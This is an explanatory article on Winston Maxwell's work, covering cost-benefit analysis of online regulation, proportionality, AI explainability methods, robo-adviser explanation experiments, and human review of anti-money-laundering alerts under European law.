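# Winston Maxwell on AI regulation, explainability and the EU AI Act

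## Winston Maxwell's career and cost-benefit approach to regulation

Winston Maxwell is a professor of law at Télécom Paris, an engineering school within the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, and writes on how law should govern algorithms. In much of this work, he asks when a rule on algorithms is worth its costs. He first developed an answer in a 2017 book on measures against harmful online content, and later applied it to artificial intelligence, mostly in papers with computer scientists and economists.

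Before becoming a full-time academic, Maxwell practised law. According to the OECD's profile page, *Winston Maxwell*, he earned a law degree at Cornell and became a partner at Hogan Lovells, where he co-led the global technology, media and telecoms practice. He also holds a doctorate in economics from Télécom Paris and a habilitation in law (the French qualification for supervising doctoral research) from the University of Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne. Some undated profiles list him as Director of Law and Technology Studies, while Institut Polytechnique de Paris' *Winston Maxwell, member of the French Academy of Technologies* (2026) lists him as "professor of law". The Academy, a national body that brings technical expertise to public debate, elected him in December 2025 as one of 18 new members.

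### The Operational AI Ethics programme

Télécom Paris launched its Operational AI Ethics programme in April 2020, and Maxwell directs it with the economist David Bounie, as Polytechnique Insights' *Winston Maxwell* notes. It pools part of the work of four research chairs, one of them on explainable AI for detecting money laundering. The launch announcement, Télécom Paris' *Operational AI Ethics* (2020), set out five themes:

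- bias and fairness, including the point at which bias becomes unlawful discrimination;
- explainability, meaning how far people can make sense of an algorithm's working or results, and what level of it is "right" in a given case;
- liability, which covers who should pay for damage and how to give designers, operators and users a reason to prevent it;
- governance and regulation, where the problem is to find the legal instruments that best trade innovation against safety;
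- AI and the public interest.

On the programme's website, Télécom Paris' *About* page now lists six research areas, including one for robustness and safety. Liability no longer has its own heading.

The team draws on applied mathematics, statistics, computer science, economics, law and sociology. It combines these fields because, according to the programme's home page, Télécom Paris' *Operational AI Ethics*, data scientists cannot deal with risks to fundamental rights alone, and lawyers can devise remedies only with people who know what the software can do.

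Two European laws frame most of this work. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, governs the use of personal data. When an algorithm makes a decision with serious effects on someone and no human meaningfully intervenes, the GDPR gives that person rights, including a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems and imposes heavy requirements on those in its high-risk categories.

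*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020), which Maxwell co-wrote, distinguishes global from local explanations. If a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, a global explanation describes the system as a whole, including what the model is for, what data went into it, how accurate it is and where it fails. A local explanation gives the reasons for one result, such as why the bank refused a particular applicant. It might show that income weighed most, or that the same application with a higher income would have been approved. A local explanation is more useful to an applicant who wants to contest a refusal, while a global one is more useful to a supervisor looking for bias across thousands of files.

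### The method of the 2017 book

Maxwell (2017), in *Smart(er) Internet Regulation Through Cost-Benefit Analysis*, dealt with government requests that search engines, internet access providers and payment companies keep people away from illegal or harmful material. His 2016 economics thesis, whose abstract appears in Institut Louis Bachelier's *MAXWELL Winston*, had already argued that such measures create costs for third parties and that regulators do not fully count those costs when they decide. A filter against pirated films may also block lawful pages, expose what people read, and burden a small provider more than a large one.

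In the chapter *A methodology for assessing regulatory options*, Maxwell proposes a procedure for governments and regulators to follow before adopting a measure. The measure's sponsor completes a questionnaire and a cost-benefit analysis, publishes both for comment, and submits them to an independent reviewer. The sponsor then reviews the measure periodically to see whether it is still worthwhile.

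In the questionnaire, the sponsor must name the harm and say how anyone would know that the rule had worked. Success can be hard to define. For example, some French policymakers were considering requiring online services to favour French content in their recommendation algorithms, but it was unclear whether the policy would succeed if every list of recommendations included one French film and nobody clicked on it. The sponsor must also list the options, from advice on browser settings to inspection of all traffic, and rate how intrusive each one is. The list must include doing nothing, which serves as the baseline. Maxwell insists that this baseline is a forecast and differs from the status quo, because markets change and police and courts may make better use of existing laws.

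Maxwell sorts benefits and costs into categories. For a measure that blocks child-abuse images, he separates four benefits and rates how strongly blocking is linked to each. The link is strong for sparing vulnerable people from shocking images and for affirming that society does not tolerate the crime, medium for encouraging wider use of a safer internet, and weak for reducing the number of abused children. Arrests do that more directly, and perfect blocking might drive offenders into better-hidden channels where the police cannot find them. Separating the benefits shows that the one that would justify almost any cost has the weakest link to the measure.

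Perfect enforcement is only an upper bound. The last few per cent of enforcement usually require far more money and block far more lawful material by mistake than the earlier ones, so the best level is normally the point where the added expense and mistaken blocking equal the added benefit.

Direct costs, such as filtering equipment or staff to handle complaints, can usually be stated in euros. For harms to privacy, free expression or innovation, which mostly can't be, Maxwell's simplest method is to label each harm on a scale from "low" to "extremely high". The labels aren't added up, but they can rule out an option that is no better than another on any criterion and worse on some, without any agreement on what privacy is worth. A final set of constraints removes any proposal with an "extremely high" harm to a fundamental right, or with more than one "high" harm.

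### A worked case: online copyright

Maxwell applies the method to three ways of reducing illegal downloads. Deep packet inspection reads the content of internet traffic and blocks material that infringes copyright. DNS blocking puts a false address in the directory that translates site names into network addresses, so users don't reach the banned site. Graduated response does not interfere with traffic, but fines people caught sharing files by rightholders' agents. The last category of harms concerns net neutrality, the principle that networks carry traffic without interfering with its content.

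| Measure | Yearly benefit | Yearly direct cost | Net | Harm to access to information | Harm to privacy | Harm to net neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep packet inspection | €500m | €400m | €100m | Low | Extremely high | High |
| DNS blocking | €500m | €100m | €400m | Medium | Low | High |
| Graduated response | €400m | €300m | €100m | Low | Medium to high | None |

Maxwell invented the figures, so the case illustrates the reasoning but isn't evidence of which measure works best. Deep packet inspection can be ruled out immediately because it has the same net gain as graduated response, does no better on access to information, and does worse on privacy and net neutrality. The constraint against "extremely high" harm would also rule it out.

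The choice between DNS blocking and graduated response is closer. DNS blocking brings in €300m more a year and intrudes less on privacy, but it blocks more lawful material and interferes with the network. Maxwell assumes that the differences in privacy and access roughly cancel out, since European case law gives the two rights equal weight. The decision-maker must then judge whether the harm to net neutrality outweighs €300m a year. The method cannot settle that question, but it can keep a minister from choosing without noticing it.

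The differences cancel out less exactly than they seem to, though, because DNS blocking is one step worse on access but one to two steps better on privacy. The legal theorist Robert Alexy, whose work Maxwell draws on, scores low, medium and high interference as 1, 2 and 4. On that scale, the two harms from DNS blocking add up to 3, and those from graduated response add up to between 3 and 5. The €300m question therefore slightly understates the case for DNS blocking.

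### Fundamental rights and proportionality

Many readers will object to counting privacy as a cost. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whom Maxwell discusses in the chapter *Balancing fundamental rights*, argued that some costs are bad in a distinctive way: "No citizen should have to bear them." On this view, violating a right remains a wrong however much other people benefit.

Maxwell bases his answer on what European courts already do. A few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, are absolute, but a government may limit privacy and freedom of expression if the measure passes the proportionality test. Under the European Court of Human Rights' version of the test, the measure must have a clear basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary in a democratic society, which means that it restricts rights no more than the aim requires. Judging necessity requires looking at alternatives.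 In the 2010 *Schecke* case, the EU's Court of Justice faulted the EU institutions for requiring publication of the names of people who received farm subsidies without considering ways of being transparent that intruded less on privacy. In effect, the institutions had skipped the step of listing options, which is part of Maxwell's questionnaire.

Maxwell follows the scholar Aurélien Portuese in reading proportionality as a form of cost-benefit analysis, and gives an example. Suppose that copyright protection and privacy protection both start at 10, and that a unit of each is worth the same. One measure raises copyright to 15 and lowers privacy to 8, a net gain of 3. A harsher measure raises copyright to 16 and lowers privacy to 5, a net gain of 1, so it passes when judged alone. But adopting it means giving up the milder measure's net gain of 3. If that lost gain is counted as a cost, the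 harsher measure's total cost rises from 5 to 8, which exceeds its benefit of 6, and it fails.

The two tests can conflict when a measure intrudes slightly more than the alternative but achieves much more. The net benefit test would favour it, but a strict reading of "least intrusive" would rule it out. Maxwell's solution is for policymakers to first set a range of acceptable results, then look for the least intrusive measure that reaches it. They should settle for the third-best result if the second-best intrudes much more on rights, but may take the second-best if the difference is negligible.

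Maxwell's method incorporates part of Nussbaum's objection. European law protects the "essence" of every right, a core that no benefit can justify violating, and Maxwell's constraint against "extremely high" harm sets a similar limit. This is a good reply to anyone who holds that rights can never be compared, since judges compare them routinely. But it makes the labels very important. The step from "high" to "extremely high" can decide whether a proposal survives, and the officials who choose the label may work for a minister who has already chosen the policy. Maxwell admits this conflict of interest in the closing chapter, *Strengths and weaknesses of the proposed methodology and areas for future research*, and concedes that independent review would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. He also proposes guidelines from the European Commission, which might state that deep packet inspection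 normally creates "high" or "extremely high" privacy costs, but this example doesn't settle which of the two labels applies, and the limit depends on that distinction.

Alexy offered something more exact than labels. His formula multiplies three numbers for the right that a measure restricts: the importance of the right in the abstract (W), the intensity of the interference (I) and the reliability of the evidence (R). It then divides by the same product for the right that the measure protects:

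(W₁ × I₁ × R₁) ÷ (W₂ × I₂ × R₂)

The measure is justified only if the result is below 1. If the rights are equally important and the evidence is equally good, a severe intrusion (4) for a medium gain (2) gives 2, so the measure is not justified. Because the scale doubles at each step, severe intrusions are hard to outweigh. The scale is less suited to small differences. Under the "right to be forgotten", people can have old results about them removed from searches on their name. A search engine might delist a page only on its local site, which covers 98% of searches in a country, or for every user in the country, which covers nearly all of them. Maxwell does not see how the scale would score the last 2%, and thinks scoring needs considerable work before regulators rely on it.

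Maxwell's boldest suggestion is to assign monetary values to rights. Economists already do this for the risk of death, and he cites a US estimate of $7 million for a statistical life and a European Commission figure of €1 million. Researchers might start from such figures, treat four years in prison as roughly four lost years of life, and then value less severe harms to privacy and speech. The principle of proportionality gives this idea little support, because a court can rank intrusions without pricing them. The argument rests on the analogy with life, and official values for a life differ several-fold. Maxwell would use the values only to compare regulatory options, and courts could ignore them.

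Politicians like evidence-based rules in the abstract but have little reason to accept a procedure that limits their discretion, so Maxwell expects the method to work best where a legislature has left the choice to an independent regulator, as in telecoms. He also calls the method too complex, as it stands, for government agencies to apply easily.

In 2020, Beaudouin and colleagues applied the simpler parts of the 2017 book's method to AI. They divide the costs of explaining an algorithm into seven kinds, suggest scoring each as low, medium or high where monetary values are unavailable, and argue that an explanation is socially useful only when its total benefits exceed its costs. They also apply the principle of proportionality. A bank that logs every algorithmic decision can explain a loan refusal months later, but the log is also a store of personal data. They cite a 2006 EU directive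 that required telecoms operators to keep traffic data for up to two years, which the Court of Justice struck down in 2014 as a disproportionate interference with privacy. A duty to keep records for explanations could face the same objection.

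## How much explanation an AI system should give, and whether it helps

Designers can make almost any algorithm explain its results, but the explanation isn't always worth producing. In a 2020 paper, Beaudouin and eight colleagues borrow an example from earlier legal work on explanation. If the law required a smart toaster to explain why the bread was ready, a manufacturer might drop the product. After a fatal accident, however, a detailed explanation could help investigators work out who was responsible and prevent a repeat. They try to turn this intuition into a procedure for deciding how much explanation a system should give.

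The procedure has three steps. The designer describes the context, then examines the technical tools that could produce an explanation, and finally chooses which global and local explanations to provide in light of their costs. The context includes four factors: who will receive the explanation, what harm the system could do, which laws and rights apply, and whether the operator needs explanations for its own purposes, such as safety certification. The recipient's expertise and available time often matter most. If a semi-autonomous car fails to slow for a cyclist, the driver needs to know immediately that the car hasn't detected anyone, while an engineer who investigates afterwards needs a detailed record of what each subsystem did.

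The paper lists seven costs of explanation. Designers must build the explanation function, and no single method suits every application. An explainable model may be less accurate than an opaque one. Logs of individual decisions are expensive to store and create a privacy risk. Disclosure can give away trade secrets, and it can work against other policies, for example by showing criminals how to avoid a fraud detector. Giving a reason for one decision also creates pressure to apply the same rule to the next, even if that case deserves different treatment. Explanation requirements can also delay new products.

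On this account, the best explanation is the one whose benefits exceed its costs by the most. An elaborate explanation could be worth more than it costs and still be a poor choice if a simpler one would do nearly as much good at a much lower cost.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to someone who earns €2,200 a month. The explanation is for the applicant, a layperson with plenty of time to read it. The harm is serious, though nobody's life is at risk. Some laws require an explanation. US banks, for instance, must give the "principal reasons" for a refusal. The bank also has its own motives for explaining the decision, since it wants to catch errors and keep the customer.

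The bank could list for the applicant the factors that weighed most, perhaps income, then existing debt, then time in the current job. It could give a counterfactual, which describes a change that would have reversed the result, such as "with an income of €2,600 you would have been accepted". Or it could provide the source code. The scores below are illustrative, and another bank could reasonably change several of them.

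| | Factor list | Counterfactual | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benefit to the applicant** | Medium | High | Low |
| Cost: design | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Cost: lost accuracy | Low | Low | Low |
| Cost: decision logs | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Cost: trade secrets | Low | Low | High |
| Cost: conflict with security and other policies | Low | Medium | High |
| Cost: less freedom in later decisions | Low | Medium | Low |
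| Cost: slower innovation | Low | Low | Low |

Source code takes little design work because it already exists, but the applicant can do almost nothing with it. Even an expert may learn little from it, since a machine-learning model's behaviour depends largely on what it learned from data. The counterfactual is more useful than the factor list because the applicant can act on it. Its costs are also higher, because a bank that names €2,600 has more or less promised to lend at that income, and some applicants may inflate their figures, although payslips limit that risk. The counterfactual looks best on these scores, but someone still has to judge whether the extra benefit is worth two extra "medium" costs.

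Some evidence suggests that refused applicants would welcome a counterfactual explanation. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) found that users generally disliked counterfactuals except after a bad outcome such as a loan denial. But the finding is about preferences, and people may prefer an explanation that doesn't help them.

The scores also depend heavily on the audience. Beaudouin and colleagues recommend counterfactuals about things a person can change, but they note that "What would happen if I were male?" can reveal discrimination. That question is valuable to an investigator even though it is useless as advice to an applicant. Source code can also matter. When a Houston school district ranked its teachers with an algorithm, a US court found in 2017 that the teachers needed the code and equations to check and challenge their scores.

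Another difficulty is that several changes might reverse the same refusal. The applicant could earn more, borrow less or stay longer in their job, and the bank chooses which of these to mention. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) warns that factor lists and counterfactuals both give the decision-maker this power, and argues that firms should at least disclose how they generate them. None of the seven costs fully covers the risk that an explanation will lead its recipient to make a bad choice.

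### What LIME and SHAP can misstate

If the bank's model is a deep neural network, nobody can simply read a factor list off it. Engineers often use a post hoc tool, which builds an explanation after the model has produced its result. One of the best known, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records the model's output for each, and fits a much simpler model to those outputs. It looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

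L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here *f* is the bank's model. L measures how badly *g* reproduces *f*'s results for applications similar to this one, and π defines "similar". Ω penalizes complexity, which keeps the list of factors short. The applicant then sees the weights in *g*, which is a different model from the one that refused the loan.

Kernel-SHAP works in much the same way but bases the weights on Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a joint result among the factors that produced it. A factor's Shapley value is the average difference it makes when the factors are added one at a time, across every possible order.

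Both tools probe the model from outside and usually work with a simplified version of its inputs, so they can miss what the model learned. Beaudouin and colleagues describe the result as an educated guess that may not match what happened inside the model.

Even a correctly calculated list of factors can mislead. For example, an applicant with a low income and a short time in their job might apply to two banks. Bank A refuses only people with both problems, while Bank B refuses anyone with either. The calculation starts from someone with neither problem and adds the two factors in each possible order. At Bank A, low income changes the decision only if it is added second, so its average contribution is one half. At Bank B, it changes the decision only if it is added first, so the average is the same. The same holds for time in the job, so both banks would send the applicant an identical list,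 with each factor at 50%. But the applicant could get a loan from Bank A by fixing either problem, and would have to fix both for Bank B. A counterfactual explanation would show this difference.

One solution is to build a model that people can read directly. *Escaping the "Interpreter's Trap"* calls for using these "glass-box" models for high-stakes decisions based on structured data, which would include most lending. This seems right wherever a readable model predicts about as well as an opaque one. Where it doesn't, the lost accuracy could matter a lot. Beaudouin and colleagues give the example of money laundering, where even a slightly better detector could greatly benefit society. They expect the trade-off between accuracy and explainability to ease as engineers build explanations into the model itself, for instance by having a neural network compute its final prediction as a weighted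 sum of features that people understand.

### The robo-adviser experiment

A faithful explanation is of little use to customers if it doesn't help them decide. French insurance law is based on the assumption that it does. Anyone who recommends a life insurance contract, which in France is often a savings product, must justify the choice based on the customer's needs. Robo-advisers, which recommend investments online with little or no human involvement, have to do this automatically. In *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts* (2023), Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell tested whether these explanations help. Astrid Bertrand, then a doctoral student at Télécom Paris, carried out the work with the ACPR, the French banking and insurance supervisor.

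The team built a fictitious adviser called Robex. It asked people about matters such as their savings goal, attitude to risk and financial knowledge, then recommended one of five invented contracts with different levels of risk. Bertrand writes in *Towards Informed Decision-making* that Robex used rules based on discussions with ACPR inspectors and attached a risk score to each answer. The team refined Robex through interviews with six consumer-protection experts and five novice users.

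ACPR's *La motivation du conseil par les robo-advisors* (2023) describes the main test. It had 256 participants, most of them novices in finance. One version of Robex gave good advice, and the other deliberately gave advice that was too risky or too cautious for the person. Each version came in four formats:

- a chart linking the customer's characteristics to the proposed level of risk;
- a similar chart in which customers could change some answers, such as the amount to invest, and see the effect on the advice;
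- the same information in sentences, laid out like a text-message conversation;
- no explanation.

That made eight groups of 32 people. *Quel degré de contrôle* (Bertrand, 2023) lists the questions they were asked. To measure understanding, the team asked what share of the proposed contract was in a "euro fund" (a low-risk fund that protects the capital), how risky the contract was on a scale of 1 to 5, and what was special about a euro fund. The team also checked whether people had understood the explanation, for example by asking which factor had weighed most. To measure trust, it had participants rate statements, including one that Robex acted in their best interest. Participants also said whether the proposal seemed suited to their situation. The team counted accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice as appropriate reliance.

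Explanations did not significantly improve understanding or appropriate reliance. The conversational format increased trust, including in the bad proposals. People understood bad proposals less well than good ones but did not necessarily reject them. Participants with less education understood the bad proposals less well and were more likely to accept them, which is worrying for a rule meant to protect customers.

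This fits poorly with part of the 2020 framework, in which Beaudouin and colleagues count user trust among the benefits of explanation and suggest that letting people vary the inputs can help them develop both trust and understanding. The editable chart let people vary the inputs but did not significantly improve their understanding. Greater trust is also a benefit only when the advice is good, so in the bad-advice groups it should count as a drawback.

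The experiment was fairly small, however. Comparing the 64 people who saw one format with the 64 who saw no explanation gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, or roughly 25 percentage points in acceptance, so a modest improvement could easily have gone unnoticed. Some of the differences that Bertrand marks in the results also reach only p ≤ 0.07, looser than the usual threshold of 0.05. The choice of questions may matter too. Every group, including the one without explanations, saw a description of the contract and definitions of the main terms. The three questions on the recommendation were about the contract itself, so explaining why it was chosen could do little to improve the answers.

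Télécom Paris' *Human–where–in the loop?*, an account of a 2023 webinar, calls the explanations counterproductive to the purpose of the regulation. That claim is too broad, because the harm the ACPR reported came from the conversational format. The legal duty to explain may also have a benefit that the experiment didn't measure. Bertrand points out that written reasons leave a record that helps supervisors monitor insurance sellers. The duty could be worth keeping for that reason even if customers gain little from it.

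### Real customers and real money

The participants in the Robex experiment were paid volunteers choosing among invented contracts, so they lost nothing by choosing badly. People investing their own savings might read more carefully or ask a relative for advice. But a simulation lets researchers test whether people reject bad advice by deliberately giving them some, which they could hardly do to real investors.

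In *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026) ran a trial with real customers of a leading French robo-adviser, covering 4,645 savings contracts. About half of the customers saw a bar chart of the factors behind their recommended risk profile, and the others saw only the recommendation. The two groups accepted the recommendation at statistically indistinguishable rates. The trial was large enough that it would probably have detected a difference of about four percentage points. It is therefore much stronger evidence than the Robex experiment that such explanations don't greatly change acceptance. First-time customers and people using phones were more likely to accept the recommendation, whether or not they saw the chart.

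Unfaithful explanations can't account for this result, because the chart came directly from the adviser's scoring rules, without a tool like LIME. But the chart showed averages for everyone with the same risk profile, so it didn't fully explain the individual customer's result. Acceptance is also an ambiguous measure. If the chart helped some customers spot an unsuitable recommendation and reassured others about a suitable one, the two effects could have cancelled out.

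Explanations have done better in studies that measured other outcomes. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), participants who had received explanations were willing to pay more for an algorithm's financial advice once it was no longer free. The effect was statistically significant for global explanations (p = 0.015) and performance-based ones (p = 0.006), but only marginally so for feature-based ones (p = 0.057). In *Explaining Algorithms*, Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026) surveyed representative samples of adults in France, Germany and Italy about six algorithmic systems. They found that a non-technical explanation made people modestly more willing to delegate decisions to the systems, though concerns about privacy remained.

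Willingness to pay or delegate mainly benefits the seller. It benefits the customer only if the advice is good, and the seller's interests may differ from the customer's. *Agentic AI* (2026) notes that many robo-advice platforms make money from affiliated funds, or by placing customers' uninvested cash in accounts that pay below-market interest. Such a platform could profit from an explanation that increased customers' trust without improving their understanding.

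### Interactive explanations

Perhaps a fixed chart is a poor way to explain anything. *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020) recounts the researcher Tim Miller's findings that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, that they pick out one or two causes, and that they explain things in conversation. Much work on interactive explanations starts from these findings.

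Bertrand, Viard, Belloum, Eagan and Maxwell reviewed 48 studies of such explanations in *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* (2023) and sorted the techniques into three types. With a selective explanation, users choose what to look at, as when a refused loan applicant clicks on "debt" to see more about that factor. With a mutable one, they change something and see the result, as with Robex's editable chart. With a dialogic one, they ask questions, for example by typing "would a smaller loan have been approved?" into a chat window. Robex's message format is a weak example of this last type, because it looked like a conversation but presented the same information as the chart.

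Across the 48 studies, interactive explanations made systems seem more useful and improved the joint performance of the person and the AI system, but they took longer to use. The extra time hardly matters to someone with a week to contest a loan refusal, though it could make these explanations impractical for a driver. Results on mental effort and overconfidence conflicted. The gain in joint performance is more persuasive than the gain in perceived usefulness. The Robex participants' trust rose without any significant gain in understanding, and people's sense that a system is useful could be just as unreliable.

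A later study suggests that real dialogue doesn't eliminate overconfidence. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a conversational assistant with a dashboard of explanations. Trust and reliance increased with explanations, but people relied too much on the AI system with either interface. This supports the concern about Robex's conversational format and extends it to explanations that aren't conversational.

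Bertrand planned a different approach for Robex, based on curiosity. The adviser would start from what the customer already knew, then use a question or a story to point out a gap in that knowledge before giving the explanation. The aim was to get people to think about the advice without irritating them by forcing them to. The 600 participants would see either this version, a fixed list of factors, or no explanation. The team would count clicks on definitions of financial terms as one sign of curiosity, and would check whether participants could spot a bad proposal.

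## Human oversight of algorithmic decisions, tested on anti-money laundering

In banks, hospitals and public offices, an employee may review what an algorithm proposes before anyone acts on it, and European lawmakers rely heavily on that employee as a safeguard. Maxwell devoted his habilitation to this practice. He began a talk on the habilitation, *Le contrôle humain des systèmes algorithmiques* (Maxwell, 2023), by asking how to make sure that the human adds value "(and not the opposite…)".

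The laws are little help with this question. Maxwell collected more than a dozen expressions for human involvement from European texts and called the vocabulary "chaotic". Even the AI Act uses "human oversight" in English and "contrôle humain" in French, which Télécom Paris notes don't mean quite the same thing.

### Kinds of oversight and their purposes

Maxwell separates controls on a whole system from controls on individual results. His five types appear below with invented examples from banking.

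| Control | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System: design | Chooses the criteria and their weights | Decides how much a large cash deposit should count |
| System: tests and audits | Checks regularly that the model still works and isn't biased | Compares alert rates across groups of customers |
| System: human on the loop | Watches the running system and can interrupt it | Suspends a model when alerts triple overnight |
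| Individual: human in the loop | Reviews a result before the decision | Reads an alert and decides whether to report the customer |
| Individual: contestation | Reconsiders a decision that someone challenges | Hears a customer whose account the bank has closed |

Human-in-the-loop review can take three forms. The reviewer may proceed much as a court would, check the result against other information, or check it without any other information. In the last case, the reviewer seems to contribute nothing except perhaps formal approval.

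A signature can still be useful, because detecting errors is only one of the three purposes Maxwell gives for oversight. Another is fair procedure, which means that people can take part in decisions about them and be judged by a fellow human. The third is responsibility, which means that somebody must justify the decision and answer for it. Oversight can serve one of these purposes without serving another. A clerk who listens to a refused applicant may treat that person fairly without finding any error, and a manager may answer for hundreds of decisions without having read them.

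The legal scholar Melanie Fink similarly distinguishes roles concerned with outputs, process and accountability. According to Leiden University (2026), she argues that people are not very good at checking an algorithm's accuracy but can give those affected a hearing. If so, a law that justifies human review mainly as a way to catch mistakes relies on people for a task they don't do well.

Maxwell sets three conditions for effective oversight. Reviewers must know how the algorithm works and where it fails, they must think about the case in its context, and they must have the authority and practical means to change the decision. An analyst with three minutes for each alert might meet the first and third conditions but not have enough time to meet the second.

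### The performance paradox

Even a careful reviewer can make a good algorithm's results worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an algorithm errs in 20 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer examines all 1,000, corrects 10 of the errors, and wrongly overturns 29 correct results. The reviewer has left about 97% of the correct results alone, which most managers would consider a decent record, but with 10 original errors remaining and 29 new ones, the total has risen from 20 to 39.

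The general condition is simple. If *e* is the algorithm's error rate, *c* the share of errors that the reviewer catches and *w* the share of correct results that the reviewer spoils, review reduces the number of errors only when

e × c > (1 − e) × w

With an error rate of 2%, a reviewer who catches half the errors must wrongly change fewer than about 1% of the correct results to improve overall accuracy. With an error rate of 20%, the same reviewer could wrongly change up to 12.5% and still break even. The more accurate the algorithm, the fewer mistakes the reviewer can make before the review lowers accuracy. But the formula treats all errors as equally bad. If the 10 corrected errors were wrongful arrests and the 29 new ones were short delays, the review could well be worthwhile.

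Maxwell's "performance paradox" also has a psychological side. Organisations normally deploy an algorithm because it scores well, and Télécom Paris explains that the high score can produce automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It can also produce what Maxwell calls accountability bias, presumably a tendency to choose the decision that is easier to defend. Reviewers who almost never disagree with the algorithm will rarely correct its errors, and those who make a point of disagreeing will introduce new ones.

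At the same webinar, Thomas Baudel of IBM France cited an IBM study in which an algorithm was counterproductive if it performed below 70%, and human intervention made the results worse if it performed above 80%. If "performance" means the share of correct results, the 80% threshold implies that the share of errors reviewers corrected was about four times the share of correct answers they spoiled. Better reviewers would raise the threshold, so 80% shouldn't become a general rule. IBM's method uses the algorithm's confidence in its results to decide where people should intervene, which is more sensible than having them recheck everything.

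### Cognitive biases and explanations

An explanation might help a reviewer tell a good result from a bad one. Bertrand, Belloum, Eagan and Maxwell (2022), in *How Cognitive Biases Affect XAI-assisted Decision-making*, examined how explainable AI (XAI) interacts with people's mental shortcuts. They used PRISMA, a standard checklist for systematic reviews, to narrow 285 papers to 37.

Brand (2023), in a summary of the review, says the reviewers identified 53 biases. When a paper didn't name a bias, they inferred it from existing taxonomies, surveys or general knowledge. The count therefore partly reflects their own judgement, and it doesn't show which biases do the most damage.

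They grouped the interactions into four classes:

- Biases shape the design of explanations, including the interactive ones described earlier.
- Biases distort evaluation. Users' preferences and prior knowledge affect how they rate an explanation, and they may fail to notice that a display has changed.
- Explanations can reduce a bias. They can temper excessive optimism about an algorithm before someone starts using it.
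- Explanations can make a bias worse. Studying one takes effort, and a busy user may simply trust the system or misapply what the explanation says.

The review's seven proposals are mostly a research agenda. It calls for research into which biases are harmful, since some are useful or neutral, and for a theory for deciding which to tackle first. It also calls for a fuller account of who uses explanations and of those users' social and emotional behaviour. It suggests supplementing user studies with benchmarks based on human judgements, and testing other features of the interface, such as the timing of an explanation or a step that makes users reconsider. The last proposal concerns users' autonomy and accountability, and includes adversarial explanations that help people notice when the system is wrong. Adversarial explanations seem the most useful idea for oversight, because they give the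 human reviewer reasons to doubt the result as well as to accept it.

### Reviewing money-laundering alerts

Banks must detect and report transactions that may hide criminal funds, and already employ many people to review the transactions their software flags. Maxwell and Bounie studied this work through a research chair on explainable AI for anti-money laundering (AML), which ran at Télécom Paris from 2020 to early 2025. Their partners included PwC, the software company Dataiku, the bank Crédit Agricole and the ACPR.

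Carnot TSN's *XAI-4-AML Chair* (2025) describes how banks look for money laundering. A bank's system compares transactions with several hundred predefined scenarios and raises an alert when one looks suspicious. Analysts at several levels review the alert and may report the customer to Tracfin, the French financial intelligence service. Some banks also use machine learning to handle some of the alerts that the older rules generate, or to help analysts review them faster.

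The results look poor for the money spent. According to Carnot TSN, authorities seize only 5% of laundered and terrorist funds. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that they seized less than 1% of illicit financial flows worldwide. Both figures are rough because nobody can observe the total directly, so the difference between them isn't evidence of progress.

The overwhelming majority of alerts are false, partly because criminal transactions are rare. Maxwell's chapter *Meaningful Human Control to Detect Algorithmic Errors*, in *Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), includes the base rate fallacy among its types of AI error. People commit this fallacy when they forget how rare their target is. Suppose that 100 of a million transactions are criminal, and that a detector catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It produces 10,089 alerts, more than 99% of them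 false, even though it classifies about 99% of all transactions correctly.

This changes how the performance paradox applies. The detector's error rate among alerts is so high that even a mediocre analyst who closes most of the false ones will remove far more errors than the analyst adds. But the 10 criminal transactions that the detector missed never reach an analyst, and only the people who design, test and audit the detector can do anything about them. If a bank adds a machine-learning model that removes most false alerts, the analysts receive a smaller and more accurate set, and the paradox applies again.

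Besides showing automation bias, analysts may also trust the machine too little. Someone who has closed 200 false alerts in a row may well close the next one without much thought. If a learning model recommends closing an alert, the same person may make the opposite mistake and agree too readily because they are tired.

Maxwell's example of a helpful explanation is an alert that points to a €10,000 cash deposit by someone whose job doesn't involve handling large sums. It tells the analyst what to check. The customer may have just sold a car, which the bank's file or a phone call might confirm. A list of weighted factors with nothing to verify would help the analyst much less.

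Maxwell warns that too many explanations could make a human auditor trust the tool too much and become less vigilant. He draws this from the robo-advice experiment, but its participants were mostly novices choosing an investment, whereas AML analysts are trained staff who see alerts all day. The warning is reasonable but needs to be tested on analysts.

The supervisor's demands are another obstacle. Banks must map the risks their customers pose and show that a scenario covers each one. A model that looks for abnormal behaviour has no list of scenarios, so it cannot currently meet this requirement. The ACPR also wants proof that new systems work. Maxwell suspects it would ideally want the old systems kept running beside the new ones, which would cost banks more.

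### Secrecy and fundamental rights

It is hard to show that an AML system works because banks rarely learn what happens to their reports. In *Current anti-money laundering (AML) techniques violate fundamental rights*, a 2020 summary of their research from Télécom Paris, Bertrand, Maxwell and Xavier Vamparys cite data suggesting that law enforcement authorities investigate only 10% to 20% of these reports. Without feedback, neither an analyst nor a machine-learning model can learn which kinds of report were worth sending.

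The missing feedback is also a legal problem. A government can hardly show that monitoring is necessary, and so proportionate, if it doesn't know whether the monitoring works. Bertrand, Maxwell and Vamparys (2021), in *Do AI-based anti-money laundering (AML) systems violate European fundamental rights?*, identify this as one of five problems. The others are that AML laws are too vague about monitoring, that the same intrusive methods are used for offences from terrorism to tax fraud, that people never find out when an alert targets them, and that no oversight body considers effectiveness and fundamental rights together.

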